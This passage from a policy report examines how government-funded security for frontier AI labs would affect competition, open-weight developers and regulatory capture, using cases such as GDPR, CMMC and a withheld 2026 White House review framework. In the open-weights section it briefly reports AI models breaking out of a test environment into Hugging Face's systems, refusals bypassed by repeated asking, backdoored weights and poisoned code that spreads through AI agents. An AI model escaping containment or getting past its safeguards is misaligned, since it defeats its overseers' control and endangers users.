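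An index of 171 describes a market with hundreds of small suppliers, unlike frontier AI. Audience measurement, which means counting a site's visitors, is a better comparison. Its index before the law was 4,116, close to the 4,067 that Menlo Ventures' figures give for sales of AI models to businesses. It rose by 239 points in the first week and returned to its original level by December. So concentration can rise temporarily after a new rule, even in a market that one company already dominates.

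Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because their products were better or seemed legally safer, but the data can't distinguish between these reasons. If legal safety was the main one, banks might respond to a new AI security standard by moving their business to the labs they expect to pass. Many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could drop a third supplier as easily as a website drops a vendor. But a small vendor that loses customers for six months can survive on low costs, while an AI entrant might have to raise billions of dollars for its next training run in that time. A standard that controlled access to chips would probably also be harder to ignore than the GDPR was in 2018.

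### Cybersecurity certification for defense suppliers

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the closest of these cases to a security standard for labs, because it is meant to stop theft by foreign states, among others. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow NIST security requirements since 2017, but for years the government mostly relied on their own assurances that they complied. When the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were breaking the rules, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS. CMMC was supposed to fix this. From November 2026, its second phase would have required many of these contractors to pass an outside assessment before competing for work.

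Official estimates of the cost to a small firm vary widely. The highest come from a July 2026 Small Business Administration news release (SBA 2026). The lowest, reported by DefenseScoop, are Pentagon estimates for an earlier draft of the rule.

| Estimate for a small firm | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, Level 1 | Checking its own basic protections | Nearly $6,000 |
| Pentagon, Level 2 | Checking its own compliance with the NIST requirements | Over $37,000 |
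| Pentagon, Level 2 | Preparing for and passing an outside assessment | About $102,000 |
| SBA, self-assessment | All compliance costs | About $388,600 |
| SBA, outside assessment | All compliance costs | Up to about $593,800 |

The Pentagon's $102,000 estimate is for a firm that already meets the NIST requirements, which have been legally binding since 2017. CSIS points out that this excludes new computer systems, security staff and repairs to a weak network. The SBA's figure includes them. The Pentagon's figure is a fair estimate of what CMMC adds for a firm that has been following the rules, while the SBA's is closer to what a newcomer would pay. However, the SBA speaks for small businesses, and it describes its higher figure as what a firm's costs can reach, not what most firms would pay.

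A certificate generally lasts three years, so $593,800 is about $198,000 a year, or 4% of revenue for a supplier with sales of $5 million. A supplier with sales of $500 million would have a larger network to protect, but even if it paid five times as much, it would spend only 0.2% of its revenue. At the lowest level, small firms may even pay more in dollars than larger ones, since the Pentagon estimated a larger company's cost at about $4,000.

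CSIS notes that a company seeking its first defense contract may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it earns anything, while established suppliers already have networks that comply. During the rulemaking, someone asked the Department of Defense to give new bidders more time. The department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) gave them no general delay, but it let a firm with certain security gaps win a contract and then take up to 180 days to fix them. The Department of Defense (2024) had also refused to let contractors simply assess themselves, reasoning that information is worth just as much to a thief when it is stolen from a subcontractor.

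A shortage of assessors could also have kept firms out. CSIS counts 92 approved assessment organizations in late 2025, and the SBA expected that more than 120,000 small businesses would have to comply. Some of those businesses could have assessed themselves, but a firm waiting for an outside assessment would have lost contracts however good its security was.

The Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements on July 13, 2026, mainly because of its effect on small businesses. Nobody has published a count of firms that left the market because of the rule. The SBA says only that many had left or considered leaving. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports a forecast from government research that many would leave. Three aerospace companies told Reuters reporters Lampert and Stone that they each had a handful of suppliers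 who would not comply with the stricter requirements.

The Pentagon then asked industry for comments and got more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). But companies that dislike a rule are more likely to comment on it, and their support for a delay doesn't show that they would leave the business. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes the short- and medium-term changes a task force had outlined by late October. Since the second phase never took effect, its full impact on exits is unknown.

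CMMC is thus good evidence that a security standard costs small firms proportionally more, but weak evidence about how many would quit. An AI entrant can raise far more money than a machine shop, but its security bill would also be far larger. In the earlier example with invented figures, securing a lab cost the entrant a full year's revenue, compared with 4% for the small supplier here. A defense supplier can also avoid the rules by selling to civilian customers, but a lab could not escape a law that applied to every frontier model.

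The political outcome may matter as much for AI as the costs. After small firms complained, the Pentagon suspended the outside checks for everyone, including large contractors that could afford them. Contractors still have to protect the information, but for now the government is relying mostly on self-assessments and its own spot checks. If entrants had to meet a security standard for AI labs without help, they might persuade a government to suspend it too, which would leave the leading labs' weights less secure.

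### Grants to small firms

The evidence is more encouraging for programs that do the opposite and give money to small firms. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied research grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those at the top, so Howell could compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. These firms should have been about equally promising, which makes this a stronger design than in any of the three cases above.

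A first-stage grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. It also increased patents and revenue, and it helped most when firms had trouble raising money elsewhere. Second-stage grants of about $1 million had little effect.

Howell also concluded that the grants attracted investors because the money let firms build and test a prototype, and probably not because investors treated the grant as a government seal of approval. This is some evidence that a lab wouldn't gain much just from being chosen by the government. A security seal is different, though, because an agency that has tried to break into a lab knows something about its security that customers can't easily find out.

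The results don't show that security grants would help AI entrants as much. Unlike a prototype, a better-guarded building gives investors nothing to look at, and $150,000 is very little compared with the cost of a frontier model. Howell's finding probably applies best to young companies like the 30-person start-up with a valuable algorithm, for which modest help could decide whether it gets any protection at all.

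### A model of subsidies to incumbents

In *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth* (2018), Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and three co-authors studied the broader question of what happens to an economy when the government subsidizes existing companies. In their model, some firms are good at innovating and others are not, and good firms can become bad ones as they age. They all compete for a limited number of skilled workers. A subsidy to incumbents helps the weak ones survive and keep workers who would have achieved more at a better firm or a new one.

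The economists fitted the model to US Census data on firms' output, research and patents. In a 2013 draft, spending 5% of national output on subsidies for incumbents' research made people about 1.5% worse off, because it discouraged good firms from entering. In the published version, taxing incumbents' continued operation made people about 1.4% better off, because weak firms closed and released their skilled workers, which subsidizing incumbents' research could not achieve.

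Part of this fits AI well, since labs compete fiercely for chips and a small number of researchers. But the harm in the model comes from supporting firms that are bad at innovating, and the leading labs are presumably among the best. The model is therefore a better argument against continuing to support a lab that has fallen behind than against supporting today's leaders. It also omits foreign espionage. If an unprotected lab's secrets went to a hostile state, the loss could easily exceed the benefit of moving its researchers somewhere more productive.

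### What this suggests for AI labs

A security standard without financial help would probably burden the smallest developers most. Certification costs and the first week of the GDPR both support this prediction. How long the effect lasted would probably depend on enforcement. If nobody checked compliance, the standard might do little lasting harm to competition, but it would not improve security much either.

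It is less certain that selective support would make things worse for the firms left out. SEMATECH is the only case here in which the government subsidized the leaders directly, and the data don't show that outsiders' profits fell. Members did cut their own research spending, so a government that funds labs' security should expect them to cut spending on security they already pay for. If it gave a lab $500 million and the lab cut its own security spending by $200 million, the country would get $300 million of extra security and the lab would have $200 million for other things.

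This evidence can't show how large these effects would be for AI. The studies relied on dozens of chipmakers and thousands of websites, while frontier AI has perhaps ten American developers. A 10% fall in the number of small suppliers would be a modest change in the defense industry, but among ten labs it would mean one company leaving the market. Statistics could hardly show whether security costs caused that exit. Officials would have to ask the company and its investors, and compare its plans from before the standard with what it did afterward.

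## Developers that publish their model weights

None of these precedents involved companies that let anyone copy their most valuable asset, as open-weight AI developers do. A program to stop spies from stealing weights could still help these developers, because they keep their weights private until release and never publish some of what a spy would want.

### What an open-weight developer has to protect

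The Chinese company Moonshot began offering its model Kimi K3 to customers on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights on July 27, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). If an American developer followed the same schedule, a thief who copied the weights on launch day would have them only 11 days before the public. A thief who copied them during testing would have them earlier, but probably by a few months at most.

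Secrecy matters much more if the developer might change its mind about publishing. Tests in the last week before release might show that a model can help design a dangerous virus. The developer could then keep the weights private, but only if nobody had already taken them.

Some developers publish the weights of certain models and keep others private. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), Meta offers its model Muse Spark 1.1 only as a closed service but plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. OpenAI mostly sells closed models but also has an open one. These developers' private models need the same protection as those of a fully closed lab.

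Publishing weights also doesn't reveal how the developer produced them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Training methods can therefore stay valuable to a thief after the weights are public.

Protection against tampering may matter more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. If a closed lab finds a backdoor in its model, it can replace the copy on its servers, and every customer gets the repaired version. An open-weight developer can post a corrected file, but it can't make people delete the old one, and it may not know who has it.

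Developers can guard against some tampering cheaply by publishing a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file that lets users check their copy is genuine. But a fingerprint doesn't help if an intruder altered the model during training, because the developer would then be vouching for the altered version. Preventing that requires secure training systems and trustworthy staff, just as it does at a closed lab.

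The websites that distribute models are also a target. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, attribute the breakout to OpenAI running the test with reduced safeguards and inadequate isolation. An intruder with that kind of access might be able to replace a popular model's files with altered ones. Woodward and Rogoyski also describe attackers "poisoning" public code collections so that AI agents that use them spread malicious code into other software.

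A developer that publishes its weights still needs to protect its computing infrastructure and staff. An attacker could interrupt a training run or steal customers' data, and a foreign intelligence service could bribe an engineer who knows the training method. Screening staff and sharing warnings about attacks would help an open-weight developer about as much as a closed one.

### Three ways a program could hurt them

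A support program limited to companies that keep their weights confidential could exclude open-weight developers, even one whose unreleased model was among the most dangerous in the country. In the earlier comparison of eligibility rules, the hypothetical open-weight developer passed the capability test only because of such a model.

MacCarthy reports that the federal government's voluntary review of new models apparently has a similar exclusion, leaving out open-weight models. For now this mostly benefits their developers, who avoid the review. But if an agency used the list of reviewed models to decide which companies to protect, the exclusion would deny those developers protection. Officials could avoid this by considering what a developer is keeping secret now instead of whether it usually publishes its models.

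The program's terms could also forbid developers from publishing their model weights, though this is only a prediction. Officials might hesitate to spend $300 million keeping a model from China if the developer planned to publish it, because China could then download it too. If the terms did forbid publication, a developer whose business depends on it would have to refuse the help.

A secure data center could restrict publication even without such a term. The limits on outgoing data in the Institute for Progress's sprint would slow a release, because publishing a model means moving all its weights out. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight and a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day, moving them out would take 280 days. The facility would need a faster channel for approved releases, and whoever controlled that channel could block publication.

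A condition that developers test their models before publishing them would be easier to defend. It would be unfair only if closed labs with equally capable models didn't have to test theirs.

Government support for closed labs could also look like an official judgment that open models are unsafe. A hospital choosing between a closed model and an open one might take the government's protection of the closed model as a warning about the open one, even if the government only wanted to prevent theft.

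Warnings about open models don't seem to have deterred many users so far. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. In August 2026, after weeks of public argument about the dangers of Chinese models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek overtook Google in requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. But OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch models, and about a quarter of the developers surveyed named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle. Hospitals and banks would probably care more about an official signal than these users do.

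The government has also sent mixed signals. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that in the same week of July, the Trump administration defended open-weight models and accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology. Erratic treatment of closed models can also push customers toward open ones. A letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) warns that the administration's unpredictable approach strengthens the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

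### The dispute of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, companies fought over restricting Chinese models after Kimi K3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of website coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. The fight involved many of the companies that would also want to influence who gets government security support.

OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarizing New York Times reporting, says the two labs cited national security when they pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals.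 Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had already blamed calls for regulation partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture". He later made the same charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models.

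On July 22, the newly formed Little Tech Association sent letters to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Nearly 200 American start-ups backed the appeal, and the signers included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. They said a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

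Larger companies followed two days later with a joint statement. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the 25 original signers, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI was among 32 signers by the end of the day, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). By August 3 there were more than 270 signers, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

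The signers asked the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also asked it to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models, but they did not ask for help protecting their own systems.

Amodei responded in a July 27 post for Anthropic, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei argued that barring American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop a hostile government or a terrorist. Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

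OpenAI also denied that China's progress was an argument against openness. A spokesperson told Axios that this progress showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks.

These positions are compatible with the New York Times report, because a company can push for restrictions without asking for a ban. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips and could not distill its models, but that doesn't show its security concerns are insincere. The other side also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and many start-ups build their products on cheap Chinese ones. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

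After the outcry, the administration dropped the idea of restrictions for now and turned to making American models more competitive. So open-weight developers and their allies had enough influence to stop a policy that two leading closed labs reportedly wanted in some form. They might have less success opposing a security program, because its eligibility rules would attract less attention than a ban and its details could be classified.

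### The security case against equal treatment

The main argument for treating open-weight developers differently is that publication is permanent. If a closed lab learns that criminals are using its model, it can ban their accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer loses those options once people have downloaded the weights.

Users can also remove safeguards from an open model, in some cases within minutes, as MacCarthy acknowledges. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AISI got around the refusals just by asking again a few times.

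How much harm this does depends on how capable the open models are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, compared them with closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also compared them on attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

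The best open model that AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the simulated networks as one released just under seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. The results apply only to cyber capabilities.

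Other measurements give a similar range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. Mozilla estimated the gap from the length of the tasks a model can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index and counted the days since a public closed model first reached the best open model's score.

| Measure | Best open-weight model | Gap |
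|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, general index, December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, American open models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The gap grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later. The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

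Models only a few months apart can also differ greatly in what they can do. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The closed models had their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from them.

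AISI sees the gap between the release of a closed model and that of an equally good open one as time for defenders to prepare. A company with access to the best closed model can find and fix its own security flaws before attackers get an open model that is as good. Amodei doubts that access to equally capable models would help defenders as much in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but a vaccine could take years to make and distribute.

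All of this supports controlling what developers publish, but it doesn't justify leaving their unpublished models unguarded. If an open-weight developer has a model too dangerous to release, a thief could do as much damage with it as with an equally capable model from a closed lab.

### Arguments for treating them equally

MacCarthy wants open and closed models to face the same safety reviews, since publishing a model's weights shouldn't excuse a company from testing it. Whether open-weight developers should get the same government-funded security help is harder to decide. Their defenders make three arguments about the benefits of open models. These arguments are also relevant to whether a program should discourage publication.

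The first argument for open models is that they limit the power of a few closed labs. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that banning them would give a small group of American companies "a legally protected moat", and that competition from open models holds prices down. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. According to Menlo Ventures' figures, only about 5% of business spending goes to companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But spending understates the importance of open models, because many have no license fee and customers can force a closed lab to lower its prices by threatening to switch.

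Another benefit of publishing weights is outside scrutiny. The signers of the joint statement argued that researchers can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. AISI agrees that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. However, researchers can do less with the weights alone than with both the weights and the training data. Amodei also disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. A government could also give researchers access to closed weights, but it would then decide which researchers got access.

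Open models also protect customers against losing access to closed ones, because no one else can switch off a copy that runs on a customer's own machines. When export controls forced two Anthropic models out of public use in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one part of a country's strategy but find this hedge more vulnerable to political decisions than people commonly assume. In July, for example, American officials considered restrictions. If cloud companies could not deal with Moonshot, a customer without its own hardware might have trouble running Moonshot's models. For American allies, open-weight models from an American developer could therefore be a useful alternative to both Chinese models and closed American ones.

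These are good reasons for a support program not to forbid publication or drive open-weight developers out of business. But they don't show that a government should pay to keep such a developer's weights secret for a few weeks. If the government wanted more American open models, it could do more by funding computing power and shared datasets, as the signers asked.

### What closed weights are worth when open ones follow

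A hostile state gains less by stealing a closed model if anyone can download a similar one a few months later. As an invented example, suppose the country loses $1 billion for each month that a hostile state has a better model than it could download. The government can pay for the earlier $300 million upgrade, which cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points.

| Time until a similar open model appears | Harm from a theft | Value of the upgrade |
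|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $4 billion | $200 million |
| 6 months | $6 billion | $300 million |
| 7 months | $7 billion | $350 million |
| 12 months | $12 billion | $600 million |

The upgrade is worth its cost only if the gap is at least six months. AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months, so whether the spending is worthwhile could plausibly depend on open models.

But the calculation probably understates the value of security. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab used a model internally for three months before release, and a thief took it at the start, a four-month gap would become seven. A secure building would also protect the lab's later models. The early months may be the most dangerous, since defenders have had the least time to fix flaws in their systems. Sabotage of a closed model would also harm its users just as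 much if an open model of similar ability existed.

Open models may also be catching up partly by copying closed ones. Stout reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, and Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, a government that spent billions on secure buildings but did nothing about distillation would delay those developers only briefly. But the current gap might be much shorter if spies could steal the best closed models at will, so a short gap is not evidence that security is useless.

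Officials should therefore decide who gets the most expensive protection by how far a model is ahead of anything a hostile state could build or download, and how long that lead will last. The leading closed labs would get most of this help, because their restricted and unreleased models are probably furthest ahead. But Meta would have an equally good claim if it kept an equally advanced model private, even if it published others, and a closed lab would have a weak claim if its best model was no better than one anyone could download.

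At the moment, this test would probably exclude the published American models even before their release. Raschka puts the best of them, Amazon Ergo, about three months behind the best Chinese open model. China would have gained little in general capability by stealing Ergo's weights in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was already free to download. Ergo could still be better at some dangerous task, or Amazon's training methods could be worth stealing, so this is not a reason to refuse Amazon all help.

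The government should help open-weight developers guard against tampering whether or not they are ahead of China, because this protects the people who use their models. Some of that help might do more good at Hugging Face than at any single developer, because securing a site that distributes thousands of models would protect the users of all of them. But a program limited to frontier developers could not pay for it.

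## Regulatory capture and political favor

A program limited to frontier developers needs someone to decide which companies qualify, and the leading labs have good reason to try to influence that decision. If they shape it to serve their own interests, the result is regulatory capture. Officials can also shape it to serve theirs, by protecting only the companies that please them. The events of 2026 offer much better evidence of officials pressuring labs than of labs controlling officials, although people often treat both problems as one complaint that the government and the labs are too close.

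### What counts as capture

In his classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They may want the state to give them money, fix prices, hold back substitute products or keep new firms out. Stigler thought a subsidy open to everyone would draw in new firms that compete the benefit away, so an established industry would prefer barriers to entry unless it could limit who received the money.

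A narrow eligibility rule limits how many labs receive security support. By Stigler's reasoning, a leading lab should care more about that rule than about the budget. If the money is split equally, the lab would get $500 million from a $1 billion program shared with one rival, but only $200 million from a $2 billion program shared with nine. The smaller program would also fund fewer of its rivals.

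A motive does not prove capture, and scholars disagree about what capture is. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) defines it broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which would make most laws examples of it. The review's narrow definition is a regulated monopoly manipulating the agency that is supposed to control it, which leaves out subsidies. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, offers a more useful definition for lab security, in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

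Carpenter and Moss think people often allege capture on thin evidence. Their approach requires an accuser to show three things:

- **Intent:** the industry wanted a policy that served its own interest and acted to get it.
- **Shift:** the policy moved away from the public interest, which the accuser has to describe in a way that others can dispute.
- **Effect:** the industry's action caused the shift, so officials would not have made the same choice anyway.

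Suppose two labs own data centers with shielded walls that block stray radio signals, and they persuade the NSA to support only labs with such walls. Emails about shutting out a competitor would show intent. A finding by the NSA's own engineers that cheaper shielding around each server works just as well would show a shift away from the public interest. But if the agency had decided to require the walls before either lab contacted it, the rule would be a mistake rather than capture.

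Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than if there were no policy, from weak capture, which only makes a useful policy less useful. If the rule about walls wasted $200 million but the program still prevented $900 million in losses to the public, the capture would be weak, and it would make sense to change the rule and keep the program.

### Lobbying, expertise and political favor

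Companies influence policy all the time without capturing it. The table gives invented examples from a lab security program.

| Practice | Example | When it is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lobbying | A lab asks Congress to pay for red teams, and entrants argue against it | When officials hear only one side |
| Reliance on industry expertise | NSA engineers ask labs how intruders got into their networks | When officials can't check the answers |
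| Capture | Leading labs get the NSA to require a building that only they own, though a cheaper defense would work as well | Always |
| Political favor | An official denies a red team to a lab whose chief executive criticized the president | Always |

Officials writing a security standard for AI labs can hardly avoid relying on the labs, because few people outside them have run a frontier training cluster. A standard written without the labs' help would probably be worse. A lab can benefit from giving good advice, but if officials adopt its proposal because it is the best available, that benefit doesn't make the decision regulatory capture.

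A captured agency does what the industry wants, while an official who hands out political favors makes companies do what the official wants. Donations make the two harder to distinguish, since a company may pay for a favor that the official remains free to refuse. Vague criteria make both easier, because an official who never has to explain a decision can give in to a lab or punish it without anyone being able to tell.

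### How labs could steer a security program

The labs that receive support would probably help write the standard they are paid to meet. Suppose a lab has spent $2 billion on an underground data center. When the NSA asks its engineers what SL5 requires, they will probably describe a similar facility, in good faith, because they know it works. If a $600 million design with tamper-resistant chips would stop the same attackers, a standard based on the lab's facility would cost every later applicant an extra $1.4 billion.

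Industries usually resist expensive standards because they have to pay for them. Government funding removes much of that resistance. A lab that expects the state to pay has little reason to point out that a requirement is excessive, and some reason to stay quiet if a rival would have to pay for it.

Labs also hold much of the information that officials need. Their logs record who has tried to break in, and their accountants know what a security upgrade costs. In 1991, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled this problem with a firm that knows its costs, an agency that sometimes discovers them, and a legislature that relies on the agency. Suppose a lab says an upgrade costs $300 million when it costs $200 million. An inspector who finds out could save taxpayers $100 million. The lab would be willing to give up almost the whole overpayment to keep the inspector quiet, perhaps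 through a well-paid job a few years later.

Independent checks reduce the danger. Under Nevo's proposal for quarterly attacks on important AI systems, for example, agencies would learn about a lab's defenses without asking the lab. But they would still depend on the lab for its history of past intrusions, and a lab that wanted more help could describe those intrusions in the most alarming way.

Staff moving between agencies and labs could influence how officials treat those labs. Retired general Paul Nakasone ran the NSA until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. The NSA director now sets the threshold for a covered frontier model, but the agency got that power more than two years after Nakasone left. His move is therefore weak evidence of influence over the threshold, although former colleagues may still take his calls. Dal Bó's review found that officials might go easy on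 a future employer or be strict to show how well they understand the industry. Researchers could test which happens by comparing officials' decisions shortly before they left for a lab with those of colleagues who stayed.

Security programs would also bring officials and labs together in classified meetings. An entrant without cleared staff can't attend, and may never learn that the meeting happened. Even with no bribe or job offer, officials who spend months with the same few companies may come to share their view of the problem. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. Cultural capture is especially hard to test for in a secret program, because outsiders can't compare what officials heard with what they left out.

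### The framework that only some companies have read

The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models before release is the best real-world case for examining these risks. Executive Order 14409 called for the framework, and officials finished it around August 1, 2026. It governs voluntary testing rather than security support, but it does involve security. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said it would likely include rules on cybersecurity, insider risk and confidentiality. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limited access for employees.

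Three large labs, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed a draft of the framework and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report summarized in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026). A White House official told Politico that the administration was also talking to "many more" industry partners. On August 4 the administration went through the finished framework with invited companies, including the three labs, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

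How far officials shut out smaller companies is less clear than critics suggest. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who said "a variety of smaller companies" attended on August 4. *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the start-up Reflection AI, which wants to build open-weight frontier models, joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a May briefing on the planned order. Some entrants were evidently included, but companies that were left out could not find out what they had missed because the White House decided not to publish the framework.

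Officials have given little explanation for withholding the text. The order classifies only the benchmark for cyber capabilities, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that wants the text released, argues that the rest appears to be unclassified. The filing quotes an unnamed White House official's response: "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Semafor reports that the White House did not respond when asked for its reasons, and that officials had told AI companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

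Twenty-eight organizations from the left and right, including Public Citizen, Common Cause, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, asked President Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that sharing it only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture", put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage, and entrench the biggest labs' models. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted the framework's standards, structure and basic operation made public. They gave no evidence that a lab had captured the process.

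On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for records. None had produced any by September 1, when the group sued. On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wanted answers about industry influence on the framework. A week later, Conner described the framework as still unpublished. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

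Officials directed CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Gizmodo. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about those reports in a June letter. Without CAISI's results, outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to a favored lab and its rival.

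The largest companies have kept negotiating directly with the president. Duball reported on September 30, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed safety commitments, including independent audits, after a meeting with Trump. The commitments impose duties on the companies that signed, so they are hardly a favor to those companies. But if Congress later made the commitments compulsory, smaller developers would have to follow rules that six much larger companies had negotiated.

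### Testing the framework for capture

The reported edits show that three leading labs tried to influence the framework, but they don't show what the labs wanted from it. The executive order directed officials to develop the framework with AI developers, so comments on a draft were expected. One edit might have pointed out that a logging requirement was technically impossible, while another might have asked for a definition that excluded a competitor. Only the second would be good evidence of anticompetitive intent.

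To show that policy shifted, an accuser first has to say what would have served the public. By a reasonable standard, the framework should cover models that would be dangerous if released, treat equally dangerous models alike, and let outsiders check how it works. The framework reportedly departs from that standard in a few places, but not all of these departures help the leading labs.

Open-weight models are excluded, although they need testing before release at least as much as closed models do, because publication is permanent. The exclusion could help or hurt their developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people expect it to help companies catch up by sparing them regulatory obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

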